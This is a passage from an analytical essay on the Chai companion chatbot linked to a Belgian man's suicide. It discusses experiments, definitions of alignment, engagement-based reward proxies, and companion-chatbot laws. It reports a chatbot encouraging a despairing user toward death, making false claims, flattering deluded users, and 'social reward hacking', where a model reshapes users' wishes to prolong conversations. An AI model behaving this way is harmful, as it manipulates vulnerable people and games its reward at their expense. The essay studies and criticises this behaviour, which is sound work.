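The best version's score is the same in every row, and so is the worst version's, so we couldn't distinguish the rows by testing only those two versions. Comparing a companion app with ChatGPT is roughly that kind of test.

The last row shows an interaction, which means that the effect of the product depends on the training:

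interaction = [h(E, companion) − h(E, assistant)] − [h(I, companion) − h(I, assistant)].

Here the interaction is (50 − 15) − (15 − 10) = 30 points, and in the other three rows it is zero. With an interaction this large, the harm can't be attributed to design or training alone, because most of it appears only when both problems are present. Fixing either one would lower the rate from 50% to 15%.

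Measuring an interaction takes many conversations because its estimate combines the random error of all four versions. With 120 conversations per version, the number MIRROR-Eval had for each product, the margin of error could reach 18 points. About 1,500 per version would reduce it to 5 points. The simulated users should include both vulnerable and ordinary people because, if the approval explanation is right, the two copies will differ mainly with the vulnerable ones.

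Even this design would not reproduce Eliza. To do that, the researchers would need a third copy, made by fine-tuning the base model directly on fiction. Comparing it with the other two would show how much protection instruction tuning gives before anyone optimises the model for engagement.

### Which versions researchers have already tested

Parts of this experiment exist in separate studies, with different models and different measures of harm.

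| Study | Versions it covers | Why it does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Instruction-tuned models with no persona | Five unrelated models, single messages |
| Xinyang Liao and colleagues | Instruction-tuned models as companions | No plain assistant for comparison |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | General models and one role-play model, all with no persona | The role-play model has no matching original |
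| Zhao and colleagues | One model before and after role-play training | Counts refusals, and role play is not engagement |
| Williams and colleagues | One model before and after training on users' approval, as a therapist | The product stays the same |
| Chai's live tests | One companion with and without selection for engagement | Measured only engagement |

Chai had the best opportunity to test this. If it had counted harmful replies as well as messages in its live tests, it would have supplied the missing results for both companion versions, though for a model without instruction tuning.

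We have the least evidence about models trained for engagement but deployed as plain assistants. The closest real example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but that update changed several things at once, and its training targeted users' approval, which is different from engagement. This case matters most to the leading laboratories, because removing a romantic persona would not help if training had already made the assistant unsafe.

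## Whether "alignment failure" describes these cases, and what depends on it

Part of the dispute is about what "alignment" means, so better experiments would not settle all of it. Yudkowsky and Soares see an alignment failure when a chatbot flatters a deluded user, while Garcia's lawyers see much the same behaviour as a product defect. The word had no single accepted definition when Carroll surveyed the field in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (2018), and it still has several. Whether the Chai case counts as an alignment failure depends on which definition we use.

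### Doing what the operator wants

Carroll quoted a definition from Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop RLHF: an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Christiano called this "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers what the AI is trying to do, not how well it does it, so an assistant that misreads a timetable and books the wrong train can still be aligned.

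Whether Chai's system was aligned with the company depends on whether "what Chai wanted" means only the target it set or also the limits it took for granted. Chai wanted conversations that held people's attention, and by March 2023 its system was choosing the replies that users seemed most likely to answer. Judged by that target alone, the system was aligned, or nearly so. But Chai's founders also did not want anyone to die, and nothing in the reward model represented that wish. A human employee ordered to keep customers talking would understand without being told that he must not encourage a customer's plan to die. If such unstated limits count, the system was misaligned even with the company that made it.

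Eliza was not aligned with the user either. Pierre wanted comfort and someone to save the climate. Eliza's model continued a story, and a reward model may have picked the continuation he was most likely to answer, but neither process optimizes for what the user wants.

It is doubtful, though, that "trying" means much for such a weak model. If Eliza's claim that Pierre's family was dead was simply a mistake, it would be a lack of ability under Christiano's definition.

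### Serving the user's interests

A system can do what people seem to want and still be bad for them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Chai's reward model is close to a pure case of alignment with revealed preferences, where "the agent does what my behaviour reveals I prefer".

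Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, raised objections to revealed preferences before companion apps were in the news, but they fit Chai well. People prefer things that harm them because they don't foresee the harm, are addicted, care too little about the future or want to hurt themselves. Any of these could be true of someone who keeps typing to a chatbot in a crisis. People also adapt to having little. A lonely man may settle for a chatbot's company because he has stopped expecting anything better, and his behaviour will then look like a preference for it.

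He also raises two measurement problems. Many different preferences can explain the same behaviour, so a user might send another message out of pleasure, fear or a wish to correct a mistake. A system also learns little from behaviour about situations it rarely observes, such as emergencies. Chai could collect millions of examples of people answering a flirtatious character and still have few of people deciding whether to live. More data of the same kind would not help much, because crises would remain a tiny share of it.

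Informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they were rational and knew the facts, come closer to what Pierre needed. He offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity, and an informed man would have known that a chatbot could not do that. But Gabriel, following Hume, points out that someone can reason well, know all the facts and still want to harm himself, so this standard would not protect such a user.

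If alignment means serving the user's interests, Chai's chatbot clearly failed. Gabriel writes that an AI aligned with people's interests would not assist in self-harm. This conclusion holds regardless of what the model was trying to do or what Chai intended.

Gabriel thinks interests alone are not a sufficient standard, because one person's can conflict with another's. He wants AI to follow fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. The Belgian conversations also fail that standard, since people of almost any moral outlook would object to a chatbot encouraging a despairing man to die. It is less clear whether the rest of the app fails it, because reasonable people disagree about whether an adult should be free to have a jealous fictional girlfriend, and a fair procedure might well allow it.

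### The user's good over time

Both of these standards leave out the possibility that talking to a chatbot changes what a person wants. That possibility is the starting point for Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. By "socioaffective alignment" they mean aligning an AI with human goals while taking into account how the AI and its user influence each other, socially and psychologically. (The second author is the same Gabriel.)

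A little notation shows what this adds. Let θₜ stand for what the user wants at turn t, and suppose the system scores a reply r by how well it suits those wants, u(r, θₜ). If replies also change the user, then

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, rₜ).

The system now has two ways to score well later. It can give the user more of what he wants, or it can change him so that he wants what a chatbot can give. For example, a chatbot cannot repair a man's marriage, but it may be able to make him care less about the marriage and more about the chatbot.

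Kirk and colleagues call one form of this "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well in a way the developer did not intend. In the social form, an AI uses social cues to shape the user's wishes and perceptions in ways that earn it a short-term reward but harm the user's long-term well-being. Their first example of such a reward is a longer conversation, which is almost exactly what Chai's reward model predicted.

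Chai's system could not have planned this, because it chose one reply at a time from a short stretch of conversation. Any change in Pierre's wishes over six weeks would have been a side effect. But social reward hacking, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, does not require a plan. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least recognise an attacker and take precautions.

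Kirk and colleagues judge a relationship with an AI partly by the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, the sense of belonging with other people. Eliza's claim that Pierre loved it more than he loved his wife worked directly against relatedness. They also list continuity as part of what makes an exchange feel like a relationship, and they hold that the user's perception matters more than whether the AI shares it. Eliza's claim to remember an earlier discussion could therefore strengthen Pierre's attachment even though it was false.

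This definition describes the harm in the Belgian case best, but it is the hardest to apply. Researchers would have to follow real users over weeks, as Kirk and colleagues recommend, and compare them with people who did not use the app. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that even then it is difficult to distinguish a legitimate change of mind from undue influence. A man who decides to leave an unhappy marriage after talking to a chatbot for a month might have been manipulated or might have thought it through.

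### A bad measure or a business decision

One reading of the Belgian case is that Chai made a familiar technical mistake. Developers can seldom write down everything they care about, so they train a system on a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with the real goal. Gabriel mentions a boat-racing game in which the score was a reasonable proxy until an AI trained to maximise it learned to collect points by going round in circles, never finishing the race.

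On this reading, Chai wanted people to enjoy its app and used further messages as a proxy for enjoyment. This works for most users, since someone who likes a story keeps reading it, but it fails when someone keeps writing out of fear or despair. Chai's live tests give this reading some support. The target that lengthened conversations most did least to bring users back, so the number of messages was an imperfect guide even to what the company wanted.

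The objection to calling these cases alignment failures is that it makes an ordinary business decision sound like an unsolved scientific problem. Nobody calls a slot machine misaligned for keeping gamblers in their seats, because that is what the casino bought it to do. Chai likewise sold access to characters and set out to make people talk to them for longer. Kirk and colleagues concede that, although manipulative behaviour can arise as a by-product of training, it is also consistent with companies exploiting users for profit, as social media platforms do when they compete for attention. They quote Replika's chief executive, who described an attraction of the product by asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises.

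One way to choose between these readings is by what the company did once it knew. A developer who has picked a bad proxy by mistake should want to replace it. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within about a week, which suggests that the model had departed from what the company wanted. Chai added a crisis message and, later, other safeguards, but it kept training models to make sessions longer, and years afterwards it still counted a rise in screen time as a success. The proxy reading is plausible for Chai's early system but much less plausible for its later ones, because the company kept the target after it had seen what could happen.

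Chai could answer that most users enjoy long conversations and that its safeguards now deal with the exceptions. That may be true, but it is an argument about acceptable risk, like those car makers and drug companies have to make. It does not show that the company failed to get the system it wanted.

The objection goes too far if it means that a better company would have avoided the problem, since models trained only for warmth also developed undesirable behaviors. A business decision explains why Chai rewarded long conversations, but not why its model wrote harmful replies in the first place.

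"Alignment failure" fairly describes Chai's chatbot if the phrase means that the system did not serve its user. It is misleading if it suggests that Chai had lost control of a system meant to do something else. The phrase fits the GPT-4o update in both senses.

### Laws about large models

Legislators have had to make a similar choice. Some recent laws apply to powerful models, while others apply to products that offer companionship. A firm that builds a companion app by fine-tuning a 6-billion-parameter model such as GPT-J can fall entirely outside the first group, even if it has five million users, some of them in California and New York.

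California's SB 53 is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. For GPT-J this gives

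6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (402 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²²,

which is nearly 7,000 times below the threshold. Fine-tuning on novels would hardly change it.

Size alone would not bring Chai's newer models under the law either. A model with 235 billion parameters, all active, would need about 70 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, roughly 175 times as many as GPT-J had. SB 53 has a separate category for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, but Chai reports about $70 million. Neither test depends on the number of users.

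The gap is deliberate. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, the bill's supporters narrowed it in response to opposition, raising the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the computing threshold.

SB 53 is also about a different kind of harm, catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. One user's suicide is far below that threshold, so the law was not written for the ChatGPT cases either, even though it covers companies like OpenAI.

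New York's RAISE Act will not apply to the small firm. Its first version set thresholds for both training cost and computation, but the final version covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature passed an amendment the following March. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White note. Illinois' SB 315 also defines its scope by computing power or revenue, so it is unlikely to apply to such a firm either.

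The European Union's duties for general-purpose models start at a lower threshold. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose, and the AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵. GPT-J's training took about a seventh of the lower figure. Other provisions of the act apply regardless of size, including a ban on manipulative AI systems that cause significant harm. A case like the Belgian one might fall under that ban today, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot's behaviour was manipulative.

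### Laws about companions

Two American states have laws specifically about companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. It sets no minimum revenue, computing power or number of users, so it covers small firms.

New York's law is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines a system as an AI companion only if it remembers earlier sessions and preferences, asks emotional questions that go beyond answering the user, and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. A romantic chatbot would normally qualify. But if a firm's model forgets everything after 1,500 words and only replies to what the user has written, the firm could argue that the model falls outside the definition.

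The two states also treat general assistants differently. New York exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and OpenAI could try to claim this exemption for ChatGPT. California exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Its law otherwise covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, which would more easily include an assistant that became someone's confidant, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Madison.

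| Rule | What brings a company under it | Does it reach the small firm? | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot in the state | Yes | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 |
| New York, companion law | Offering a chatbot with all three companion features | Yes, if its chatbot has them | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | No | In force |
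| New York, RAISE Act | The same models as SB 53 | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU, general-purpose model duties | Roughly 10²³ operations, with more duties above 10²⁵ | No | In force |

*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) sets out New York's requirements for AI companions, which have applied since 5 November 2025, according to *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* (DeFiore). A companion must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, which must include referring the user to a crisis service. The company must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human.

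California goes further than New York by requiring operators to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. A referral is only one part of that protocol. Chai's first fix, in 2023, put a helpline message underneath the dangerous reply. This would have supplied the referral that New York requires, though a court might still have asked whether it was a reasonable effort. It would have been much harder to defend in California because the chatbot still produced the dangerous reply.

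Chai's app of early 2023 would have breached either law because it had no crisis message. But neither law regulates training, so a company may keep rewarding its model for longer conversations if it has a crisis protocol. Nor does either law set a standard for how the model must behave when a user hints at death without naming it. The laws address a good part of the problem if the design account is right, but if the alignment account is right, they apply only after the model has started to fail.

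The penalties also differ. In New York the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, so a violation that lasted all year could cost about $5.5 million, a noticeable but not ruinous sum for a company with Chai's reported revenue. California instead lets injured users sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. From July 2027 operators must also tell the state's suicide prevention office how many times they referred users to help. That figure will be hard to interpret, because an operator whose app is poor at detecting users at risk could report very few referrals, which would make its users appear to be doing well.

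### Which companies regulators questioned

Regulators have also demanded information from companies, though not all from the same ones. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) dates the orders to 11 September 2025. Of these companies, only Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, is mainly a companion company. The list does not include Chai or the makers of Replika and Nomi.

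The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children. The first question is closer to Chai's training target than anything in the two state laws. However, the FTC was using its power to conduct industry studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, and it did not ask Chai.

Australia's eSafety looked at much smaller firms. On 16 October 2025 it sent notices to Chai, Character.AI, Nomi's maker and Chub AI, another companion service. Nomi's maker replied that it had seven staff, none dedicated to safety. In eSafety's survey of Australian children aged 10 to 17, 8% had ever used an AI companion and only 1% had used Chai. If eSafety had gone by popularity alone, it would probably have started with the general assistants.

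The notices seem to have had some effect. eSafety reports that Character.AI introduced age checks and closed its chats to under-18s in Australia, and that Chai stopped offering free access there. Chai said it made this change on 8 March 2026, the day before new Australian codes took effect. The codes require companion chatbots to protect children and provide crisis information. Companies that defy a direction to comply risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million, which few small developers could afford.

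Chub AI blocked Australian users altogether. A small company can leave a market more easily than Google can, but its users there may keep using the product. When Chub AI was restricting only its explicit characters, it showed Australians a message suggesting that they use a VPN, which hides a user's location.

eSafety also asked about training, which the American companion laws do not touch. Character.AI and Nomi's maker said that they fine-tuned models on users' conversations, as Chai did. Chai added that it used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic replies. One of its models ran on an outside partner's computers, and the partner checked what users wrote but not what the model answered. These answers describe what Chai trained its models to avoid. eSafety's published findings do not say what Chai rewarded them for.
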